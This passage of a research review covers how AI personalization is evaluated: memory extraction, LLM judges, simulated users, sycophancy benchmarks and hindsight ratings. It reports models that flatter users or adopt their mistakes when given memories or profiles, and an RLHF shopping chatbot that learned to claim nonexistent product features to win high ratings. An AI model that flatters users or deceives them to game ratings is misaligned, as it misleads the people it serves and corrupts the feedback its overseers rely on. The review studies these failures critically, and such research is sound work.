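The prompted model's poor showing is weak evidence against profiles in general, because the model was small and its prompt unoptimized. Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better in the leading commercial systems. But stronger models have had mixed results too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared answers written with and without access to memories of the user. With an ordinary prompt, they preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9% of the time, and otherwise judged them about the same. With a prompt that pushed the model to use memories more aggressively, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. A cautious prompt raised the share preferring memory to 43.3%. Under the ordinary prompt, memory helped the GPT and Claude models on balance, but not Gemini.

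*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) divides personalization into three stages to find where it goes wrong. Three hired annotators checked each stage, using real people's conversations with ChatGPT.

The first stage is to extract lasting facts about the user from her conversations. The annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts when the conversations were real rather than written by models. More than half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from a single translation request that someone is learning French. Others attributed details of the task to the user. For example, when one user asked for a fictional cover letter, the model recorded the applicant's five years of marketing experience as the user's own. These errors seem fixable. A small classifier trained on the annotations flagged doubtful facts for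 the model to revise, which raised the annotators' acceptance rate from 58% to over 90% in a test on 250 facts.

Next, the model has to select the facts that matter for a new question. The annotators marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while five LLMs marked 40% to 60%. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music. Agreement was higher among the LLMs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.60) than among the annotators (0.43), but it was lowest between LLMs and annotators (0.30). Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that they judge relevance as a person would.

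In the last stage, the model writes the answer. Zhang and colleagues gave the models only facts that most annotators had considered relevant, so mistakes from earlier stages couldn't affect the result. The annotators still rated 54.6% of the personalized answers equal to or worse than generic ones. The average rating was 3.18 on a scale where 3 means no preference, so personalization helped very slightly overall. Answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above 3, while those from two of the open-weight models scored below it.

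However, the annotators were strangers to the users. They rated which answer they preferred given a fact about the user, and their ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.33. A user might have welcomed an answer that an annotator thought presumptuous, or found a mistake that an annotator couldn't see. The study shows that personalized answers often don't look better to a careful outsider, but it doesn't show that they failed the users.

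### LLM judges see more benefit than people do

The same five LLMs also acted as judges, and all of them rated the personalized answers more highly than the annotators did, with averages from 3.41 to 4.02. The best judge's ratings had a correlation of just under 0.4 with the annotators' average ratings. No judge could have matched the annotators closely, since they hardly agreed among themselves, but their disagreement doesn't explain why every LLM rated the answers too highly.

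Part of the explanation is that several open-weight models, when acting as judges, gave higher scores to answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, with a phrase such as "Given your interest in machine learning". Such mentions made little difference to the annotators. Models that wrote these phrases more often also tended to reward them more as judges (a correlation of 0.90, though across only five models). Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead marked these answers down, by more than the annotators would have. A developer who picks a judge from the same family as the model being tested may end up measuring a habit the two models share.

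LLM judges do better on ordinary comparisons. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how people informally test models on their own prompts, found that judges agreed with people 89% of the time on standard prompts, close to the 94% agreement among people. On a small set of prompts adapted to particular kinds of user, agreement was lower and the results were inconclusive. A judge's agreement with people on generic questions therefore doesn't establish that it will agree with them on personal ones.

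### Simulated users get the average right and the person wrong

Simulated users are supposed to solve this problem. GPT-4o simulated Kirk and colleagues' participants using each person's demographics, description of their values, and wishes for how AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations with the four models and ranked them. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking.

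Kirk and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare a simulated ranking with the real one. Four models make six pairs. To calculate τ, they took the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, subtracted the number in opposite orders, and divided the result by six. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones average 0. They estimated the highest score a simulation could realistically reach by comparing each participant's ranking with the ratings that participant gave the same conversations.

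| Compared with the participant's ranking | Average τ | Pairs in the same order, ignoring ties | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Simulated user, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
| Simulated user, reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 69% |

People aren't perfectly consistent even within a few minutes, but the simulated users did far worse. Yet when Kirk and colleagues combined all the rankings to estimate each model's overall popularity, the simulated results correlated with the real ones at 0.98 or higher. This correlation is less impressive than it looks because there were only four models, and the simulated users shared people's tastes for long, specific and sycophantic answers. A judge with those tastes would put the models in roughly the right order without knowing anything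 about the individual users. The simulated users who read the real conversations also got the most important comparison for personalization wrong, ranking the pooled model above the personalized one.

Some of the simulated users' errors came from the order in which the models were listed. After having their own conversations, simulated users ranked the model listed first in their prompt as the best 45% of the time, and the one listed last 7% of the time. Human participants showed only a slight preference for one position. Random ordering stops this bias from favouring any model on average, but the bias still adds a lot of noise to each person's result.

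The conversations also differed. Real participants wrote in terse, ungrammatical fragments about subjects such as immigration and abortion, while simulated users wrote polished messages about universal basic income and remote work, and praised the models far more. With real people, a sycophantic message tended to draw a more sycophantic reply, but with simulated users it drew a less sycophantic one. A developer who tested only with simulated users could wrongly conclude that sycophancy corrects itself.

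GPT-4o is an old model, and researchers have since trained models specifically to imitate users. These may do better. The check is easy to repeat for any new simulator, as long as the researcher compares individual rankings as well as averages.

### What people did, and what they would allow

Participants often wrote first, or wrote most, to a model other than the one they said they liked best. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model each person wrote to first after reading the opening replies, and how many messages and characters they sent to each. The favourite implied by these measures matched the one implied by the rankings, ratings and bids only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with roughly 25% by chance. In a two-minute session, someone may write more to a model because it has misunderstood them.

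Participants also bid on a weekly subscription to each model, under rules that made honest bidding the best strategy. They learned only afterwards that no subscriptions were available. They bid 43 cents more for the personalized model than for the generic one, but only 10 cents more than for the pooled one. Participants gave their highest bid and highest rating to the same model 72% of the time. They gave both straight after the same conversation, so this agreement shows that their judgments were fairly consistent, but not whether they were right.

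The experiment ended with a survey of what kinds of personalization people find acceptable. Kirk and colleagues described six sources of information and asked whether each would make the AI more useful, leave people in control and feel comfortable. The averages out of 100 were:

| What the AI would learn from | Acceptability |
|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 73 |
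| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographics | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics, such as mood | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements | 36 |

Participants preferred active methods, in which they tell the system what they want, to passive ones that infer it (74 against 53). Chat history, which memory features use, scored almost as well as written instructions on usefulness but about 15 points lower on control. People might still accept a method that serves them badly, or dislike one that would serve them better. The survey does establish that consent is a separate issue from quality, and that users could prefer a passive system's answers in a blind comparison but stop approving of the system once they learned how it worked.

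Written instructions also proved durable. Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%. Nearly half changed the text when invited to, so people could agree with it and still want changes, but their agreement is better evidence of a settled wish than a choice made in a few seconds.

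### What a choice on the spot can settle

A blind choice is good evidence about anything a person can judge by reading, such as whether a drafted email sounds like her. If she reliably picks a personalized model's answers over those of the pooled alternative, the model has learned something about her taste. If people choose the personalized answers less often, a developer who claims that the profile improves them has to explain why.

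The same choice is much weaker evidence about a statistics lesson. Suppose a student has always rated finished answers above hints. A model trained on her ratings with P-DPO learns to give her finished answers, and she picks it in a blind test that evening. The test confirms that the model learned her preference, but not that finished answers are good for her. If she rated them highly because they were tempting, she probably picked the model for the same reason.

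Flattery makes the same difficulty worse. When the student gets the test statistic wrong, she may well prefer a model that congratulates her to one that corrects her, because she thinks her answer is right. She could make an informed judgment only after learning of her mistake, and the experiment would be over by then.

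## Tests of whether knowing the user makes a model flatter them

Suppose the student mistakenly told a chatbot last week that the test statistic is found by dividing by the standard deviation, and the chatbot saved this to its memory. A researcher who knows the right answer can test the effect of that memory before the student discovers her mistake, by asking the chatbot to solve the flour problem once with the student's memories in the prompt and once without. If it answers −1.5 without the memories and −0.3 with them, the memories have moved its answer towards her mistake.

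*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) takes the questions a model gets right with no user history and measures the share of those answers that change to the user's mistake when the model has a history. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right without history and 18 of those answers change to the user's mistake with it, the rate is 18/90, or 20%. Changes to other mistakes don't count, because the user never suggested them.

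*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive approval of the user, such as telling a student that her wrong calculation is right. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's outlook. A model can do this without agreeing with anything the user has said, for example by explaining tax policy in conservative terms to a conservative.

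Much adaptation to a user is neither flattery nor mimicry. If a student has written that she wants to solve problems alone, a model has good reason to give her hints, but her belief about a formula is no reason to change the arithmetic.

### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain and colleagues had 38 American college students use a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks, asking it whatever they normally would. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They adapted the conflicts from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

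Each model answered with no context, with a student's chats, and with a memory profile that a model distilled from those chats. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with a student's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
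| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the chats it came from, although it can't have contained more information. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect this mattered more than the facts about the student. In the two models they checked, sycophancy didn't depend on how accurately the model could describe the student's personality.

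Even irrelevant chats increased sycophancy. When the researchers replaced a student's history with ChatGPT-generated conversations of the same length about facts and writing tasks, sycophancy rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Llama's figures are the least reliable, because its answers turned to gibberish with many of the histories and the researchers had to leave those out. Comparing only a full history with an empty one would make this rise look like an effect of knowing the user.

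The Reddit verdicts are a rough standard because readers judged the original posts, and the adapted versions leave out many details so that any student could plausibly have written them.

To measure perspective sycophancy, Jain and colleagues had GPT 4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 propose policies on ten political topics, with and without each student's chats. The students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each proposal reflected their views. On average, the chats made no significant difference. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, the ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher than when it couldn't infer them at all. So models needed information about the students to mirror their politics, though some became more approving without it.

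These ratings measure resemblance, but not whether it was excessive. A conservative who asks for a policy idea may be well served by one that conservatives would support, but the same slant would be a fault if she asked for the arguments on both sides.

### Turning the memory off

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. The benchmark includes 200 invented cases that each pair a neutral question with a set of memories, some of which record the user's beliefs or identity. An LLM judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 for how far those memories improperly influenced it, and a score of 3 or more counts as a failure. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 97.8%.

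That figure doesn't estimate how often memory causes flattery in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also counted a case as failed if any of three answers failed. Judged on a single answer, the median model failed about 87% of cases, and GPT-5.2, the best model, failed 36% instead of 59%.

A comparison with memory turned off is more informative. When five models answered the same 200 questions without the memories, they failed about 30% of the time on average, far less often than with the memories. However, the judge saw the memories in both conditions, so some of those failures may be coincidental agreement. For example, if a user's memories record her belief that remote work makes people more productive, and a model that can't see them says that it often does, the judge may count the answer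 as deferring to her belief.

A judge that sees the memories could also inflate the failure rate with memory on, for example by penalizing an answer for mentioning a stored fact that didn't affect the conclusion. A judge that sees only the question, the answer and a reference answer would avoid both problems.

Pulipaka and colleagues also gave models the memories from a different case. In a sample of 50 cases, this cut failure rates from 59–100% to 6–42%. The effect therefore depends on what the memories say, not just on having memories in the prompt. But the search had selected the original memories because they caused failures on that question, so a random user's memories would probably matter less.

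Hiding memories from a model reduces sycophancy but also makes the model less likely to use helpful memories. When the researchers let through only memories worded very similarly to the question, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%, but the rate of failure to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

### What memory systems leave out

Bensal and colleagues' benchmark, MIST, relies less on a judge's opinion because its questions have answer keys. Some are exam questions in science and medicine, and others are moral dilemmas on which crowdworkers had largely agreed. For each question, LLMs wrote a conversation in which an invented user expresses a plausible misconception. The model being tested then got the question alone, with the full conversation, or with the memories that a commercial memory system had extracted from the conversation. The table shows how often GPT-5.2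 abandoned a right answer for the user's mistake.

| What GPT-5.2 had | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The top row isn't zero, presumably because a model's answers vary between runs. The memories raised the rate far more than the conversation they came from did, especially on moral questions. The difference was even larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rate was 1.6% with the conversation and 40.2% with Mem0.

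Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction, which tends to save short statements about what the user said and lose the assistant's corrections. If a chatbot corrected our student last week, her memory file might contain her mistake but not the correction. Several results support this. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was about the same whether the assistant had encouraged the user's misconception (43.7%) or challenged it (42.1%). It dropped to 6.9% when the user had accepted the correction and so stated it in their own words. Replacing the extracted memories with a summary of both sides of the conversation cut the rate from 41.0% to 12.8%, with no loss of accuracy on a separate test of factual recall.

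The wording of the prompt also mattered, so extraction isn't the whole explanation. When the researchers presented the full conversation as a set of memories, the rate on moral questions was 21.4%, compared with 12.6% under a minimal prompt. The moral questions may also be ambiguous, because a model with a user's moral principles in its prompt could be answering as she would, and a two-option question can't rule that out.

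In another version, where the invented users were right, giving models their conversations or memories corrected about 40% of the science answers the models had got wrong on their own, and between 72% and 87% of the moral ones. The models seem to defer to what a user has said whether or not it is true. A benchmark in which every user is mistaken can't distinguish this deference from a specific tendency to flatter.

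### When a memory should count

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, include cases where a model should use a memory as well as cases where it shouldn't.

| Task | Example | What to do with the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Objective facts | The user likes a city and asks for the country's capital | Ignore it |
| Limits of a preference | She likes concise writing, but her team's report has detailed requirements | Don't apply it to the report |
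| Conflict with evidence | Her favourite laptop has worse specifications than another | Follow the evidence |
| Changed preferences | She has reversed an earlier preference | Use the current one |
| Personal recommendations | She wants a suggestion to suit her taste | Use it |

The researchers tested seven memory systems with two models. Without memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of the factual questions correctly and gave sycophantic answers to 19%. With the memory systems, its accuracy fell to 56–63% and its sycophancy rate rose to 32–43%.

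Telling the model to use memory only when appropriate helped in some tasks and hurt in others. When the model had the full dialogue, this instruction raised accuracy by 31.6 points in cases where memory conflicted with evidence. But it lowered accuracy on personal recommendations by 13 to 21 points, depending on the memory system. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have considered the instruction an improvement. Asking the model "Are you sure?" was worse, lowering average accuracy by 10 to 28 points.

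Xiang and colleagues attribute more of the errors to how models use memories than to what memory systems extract. When a small model, Qwen3-8B, was tested with three of the memory systems, just over 60% of the errors occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant information. Even with the full dialogue, Qwen3-8B correctly handled less than 1% of the evidence conflicts, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly handled about 60%. Keeping corrections in memory, as Bensal and colleagues propose, is therefore likely to help most when the model is capable enough to use them.

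### The user's own profile and somebody else's

To find out whether a model flatters a user because it has her profile, a researcher has to compare its replies under her profile with those under another person's. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 14 models and 3,298 messages from invented users. Each message makes a claim, which the researchers labeled in advance as false, contested or impossible to verify. They measured inappropriate agreement, which means failing to challenge a claim that calls for correction. Their LLM grader matched the majority of three human labels on 92% of 299 examples.

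The messages stayed the same while the context in front of them changed. The long conversations in the table contained 32,000 tokens.

| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +7.0 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.5 |
| A long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
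| The user's own profile, then the technical conversation | +2.4 |
| The user's own profile, then her own long conversation | +3.5 |

The important comparison is between the two profiles. Both put a paragraph about a person in the prompt, but only the matching profile made the models noticeably more agreeable. The technical conversation rules out length as the cause, at least in this experiment. Personal conversation also raised inappropriate agreement, even when it came from a different user, so personal context can have some effect without a match. Placing a long conversation between the profile and the message weakened the profile's effect.

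All 14 models moved in the same direction, but the size of the shift ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so a developer can't use the average as an estimate for its own model.

One weakness of the swap is that Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message to suit a particular invented user. Suppose a message says "as a nurse, I can tell this is safe". A nurse's profile gives some support to this claim of expertise, while an accountant's profile contradicts it, which might make the model more cautious. Some of the difference in results between profiles could therefore come from how believable the message is. Using messages that reveal nothing about their author would remove this problem.

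The effect is also much smaller than the 45 points that Jain and colleagues found for Gemini. The two experiments used different questions, profiles and grading rules, and only one compared the effects of the user's own profile and another person's. The direction of the effect is better established than its size, and some models in both experiments barely changed.

### People like approval

OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it was too sycophantic, but people often like a sycophantic model when they try one. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o. They instructed one version of the model to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

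In a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), people who had talked with the approving version of the model for eight rounds rated themselves 25% more in the right, or about one point higher on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

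The study compared approval with condemnation, so we can't tell how much the approving version hardened people's attitudes and how much the condemning version softened them. The researchers also chose ambiguous kinds of conflict, and nobody established who was at fault, so the condemning version may have been less accurate for some participants.

Two other experiments, with 1,605 people, used a firmer standard, the judgment of Reddit readers. Participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where those readers had found the person in the wrong, then read a single reply. Those who read an approving reply felt 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to make amends than those who read a critical one. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, which made no significant difference to either outcome.

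In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly about a personal situation with unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of an AI model. For the neutral version, they used a second model call to strip out affirming language. When asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. These people were more likely than the others to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

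In a separate experiment, 391 people rated the sycophantic version above the neutral one for emotional support and for recognizing their strengths, but not for practical advice or new perspectives. Feeling understood is a benefit, and someone who wants comfort may reasonably choose the model that provides it.

The harm is also less clear when the comparison is neutral. In another study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with the sycophantic version didn't make people blame the other party in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the results don't contradict each other. But I suspect a neutral comparison would have shrunk the effects in the earlier experiments.

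None of these experiments gave the AI a profile of the person, but they show that people like approval. The profile tests show that personal information can make a model more approving. A personalized system could therefore get higher ratings partly by flattering its users, and training on those ratings can add to the flattery, as the PRISM-X results suggested.

People's preference for agreeable answers varies, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers. They subtracted how often people chose the less agreeable answer from how often they chose the more agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 points in one dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries. When a user had made a mistaken moral claim, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.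 Whether people reward flattery seems to depend on who is judging and what the researchers ask them to judge.

### When agreement is right

Much of the agreement people reward is deserved, since people in those datasets often preferred the more agreeable answer when the user's claim was correct. If our student correctly says she shouldn't reject 500 grams, a good tutor agrees with her. A model that found fault with everything she said would be a worse tutor, but it would look less sycophantic on a test with only mistaken users.

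A test therefore needs some users who are right and some who are wrong, and must score the two groups separately. Suppose a model responds to the same claims with and without a user's profile. Three hypothetical results show how the profile might affect its responses.

| | Agrees with correct claims | Agrees with mistaken claims |
|---|---|---|
| Without a profile | 90% | 20% |
| Profile makes it more flattering | 96% | 45% |
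| Profile makes it better informed | 96% | 12% |
| Profile makes it contrarian | 60% | 5% |

If half the claims are correct, the model agrees with 55% of them overall without a profile and 54% with the profile that makes it better informed, so an overall agreement rate would not show the improvement. Counting only mistaken claims would make the contrarian model look best.

To fill in such a table, someone has to decide which claims are correct before seeing the model's answers, and without using the user's belief as evidence. This is easy for the flour problem. A medical claim requires expert knowledge and perhaps a category for questions on which experts disagree. For a quarrel between friends, the best available standard may be the judgment of people who have heard only one side.

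Some statements don't need correcting. A user is usually the best authority on whether she likes jazz or felt hurt by a remark, so believing her isn't sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grading scheme has separate labels for claims that rest on faith or values and for personal experiences that nobody else can check. A model can also be kind without endorsing a mistake, for example by telling the student that many people confuse the two formulas and then showing her the right one.

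The judge's instructions have to preserve these distinctions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write marking schemes for values such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", so a judge using it would score flattery as kindness.

Even a careful judge with the right answer can't settle every case from the text. Suppose the student writes that she is finally getting the hang of statistics, in a week when she got half her problems right. Encouragement might keep her practising or convince her that she can stop. Her marks show whether she was right about her progress, but a researcher would need to know what she did next to tell whether the encouragement served her.

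## Asking people again later: hindsight, regret and endorsement

Suppose the student rates a finished answer to the flour problem 5 out of 5 on Tuesday night. On Friday she takes a quiz without the chatbot, can't remember what to divide by, and gets a similar question wrong. A researcher then shows her Tuesday's answer again, and she gives it a 2. Her first rating was partly a guess about how much the answer would help her, which she knows by the time she gives the second.

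The student's Friday rating is better evidence of her reflective preference than her Tuesday rating, though she still knows far less than Railton's perfectly informed advisor. For example, she hasn't seen how she would have done on the quiz after a hint. Time to think can also improve a judgement, even without new facts, if the person was tired and wanted to go to bed when they first made it.

### Rating a shopping assistant twice

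Training a chatbot on people's ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards answers that they like when they read them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that a model can raise such ratings by making people too optimistic about what will happen next. Their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), shows the rater a simulated outcome first. The training works as follows:

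1. A program invents a shop with three products, such as televisions, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot has the full details and the customer doesn't.
2. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, plays a customer with one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. The customer questions the chatbot, then buys one of the products or nothing.
3. In RLHS, the customer now learns whether the purchase meets the requirement. In RLHF, this step is missing.
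4. The customer compares the service at two such shops and picks the better one.
5. Training on 10,000 of these comparisons moves the chatbot towards the kind of service that customers picked.

The simulated outcomes must not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so that the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. They don't have to be very accurate.

Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by its "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid, so choosing a $1,860 television when a $1,438 one would do scores 0.77. In one simulated test, the RLHF chatbot's customers gave it an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average utility was −0.71. The chatbot had learned to claim features the products didn't have.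 The RLHS chatbot got a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher utility, 0.18.

The researchers then tried both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, chose what to ask, read the chatbot's pre-generated replies, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

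| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The RLHF chatbot is 0.05 points ahead on the immediate rating and more than a point behind on the later one. That lead is well within the noise for groups of about 100 people, so the immediate ratings are effectively tied. Even so, a developer who had only those ratings would have had no reason to avoid the chatbot that misled its customers. The immediate rating correlated significantly with how well people had actually done among those who used the RLHS chatbot, but not among those who used the RLHF chatbot.

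This is strong evidence that a missing fact can hide a large difference between two models. It is weaker evidence about reflection, because the researchers chose the participants' requirements, nobody took home a television, and both ratings came within a session of about five minutes. (The five-day trial of relationship advice, which also measured regret, left more time for people to change their minds.)

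Hindsight also corrects only the errors that the outcome reveals. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, an RLHS chatbot told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 model had them too. The customer bought the expensive one. Such a customer would find that the racks adjust and have no reason to complain. The student is in the same position if she passes her exam and never learns that she would have done better with hints.

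Waiting longer reveals more. Suppose an answer's benefit in any week lies between 0 and 1, and each week counts for 10% less than the one before, so that the most it could be worth in total is 10. A proof by Liang and colleagues implies that a comparison of two chatbots after N further weeks can be wrong by at most

0.9^(N+1) / (1 − 0.9).

This is 5.9 with N = 4 and 1.1 with N = 20. But the proof assumes that what the person wants stays the same while she waits.

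### Hindsight bias and self-justification

Knowing the outcome can also make a judgement less fair. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once it has happened, as more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result. Suppose the student has one evening left to revise, and the chatbot recommends a topic that came up in nine of the last ten exams. If it doesn't come up this year, she may rate the advice as poor and feel that the chatbot should have known, although it was the best advice available.

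Collecting ratings from many students in different years would average out the luck, but not necessarily the bias, since people may lower their ratings for bad luck more than they raise them for good luck. The shopping experiment largely avoids this problem because the chatbot had the product details, so a false claim about them was a mistake however the purchase turned out.

Self-justification can push ratings up instead. People tend to think better of a choice once they have made it, particularly if it took effort or a mistake would be embarrassing. The student may insist that an hour spent on hints was worthwhile or, after using finished answers all term, decide that she would never have understood statistics anyway. These two biases favour different kinds of help, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The shopping participants had little to defend because they spent no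 real money and were meeting someone else's requirement, so real buyers might be slower to admit regret.

A researcher can reduce both problems by changing the question. Asking the student whether Tuesday's answer was good help, given the information the chatbot had then, separates the quality of the advice from luck. Another student who doesn't know the quiz result can rate the same answer. Asking the first student which kind of help she wants with the next problem gives her less to defend than asking whether she chose badly last time. Her quiz mark is also useful because it doesn't depend on her memory of the evening.

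### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted to see

A second judgement can differ from the first even if the person has learned nothing about the outcome. In 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger and so on. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared this ranking with what 806 users said they wanted. The researchers collected the first ten tweets in each user's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user all of these tweets in random order and asked, for each one, whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

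Overall, users valued the engagement-ranked tweets very slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they valued the political tweets that the algorithm picked 0.18 standard deviations less than the recent ones. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier and, taken together, left readers feeling worse about the other side. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. Measuring time spent would therefore have missed that users would rather not see much of the political material.

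Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same tweets. They gave each tweet 1 point for a yes, 0 for indifference and −1 for a no, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one, but nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by people on the opposite side from the reader. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side as the engagement-ranked feed. Readers felt no better about either side after reading it than after reading the engagement-ranked feed.

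A system that follows a user's sincerely stated wishes may still serve her poorly. Someone who asks for fewer tweets from her opponents may end up with a poorer idea of what they think. Milli and colleagues partly fixed this by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. The drawback may also be smaller on a real platform. The third feed was drawn from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, and users might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if there had been more.

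The users' answers were only a little more reflective than their clicks, because they answered right after reading each tweet and nobody asked them a week later whether they stood by their answers. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, used a more general standard, a questionnaire about 19 basic values such as tradition, caring and independence of thought. Among 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter), posts from the accounts people followed tended to express those people's values (an average correlation of 0.30). The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated at −0.15 with the users' own.

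The posts that people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People may reply to argue, and X's published code has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest this helps explain the mismatch, but they haven't tested it causally, and the data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. The number of messages people send a chatbot may likewise be a poor guide to what they value.

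### Drawing out people's values in conversation

People can answer a yes-or-no question about a tweet without much thought. Some researchers have instead used a chatbot to help people work out what they care about before they answer.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans about how a chatbot should respond to a difficult message, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion or one from the parent of a ten-year-old who wouldn't do his homework. When a participant answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good the slogan was meant to protect, or asked about a time the participant had lived by it or a person they admired. It then listed what the participant pays attention to in such a choice, for example whether the girl can decide for herself without anyone pushing an agenda. Participants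 could edit this list, called a values card, until they were happy with it.

They then read three stories, also written by GPT-4, in which someone moves from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers define a new value as wiser if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one. This could be because the new value captures what really mattered about the old one, or because it balances the old one against something else. Where most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

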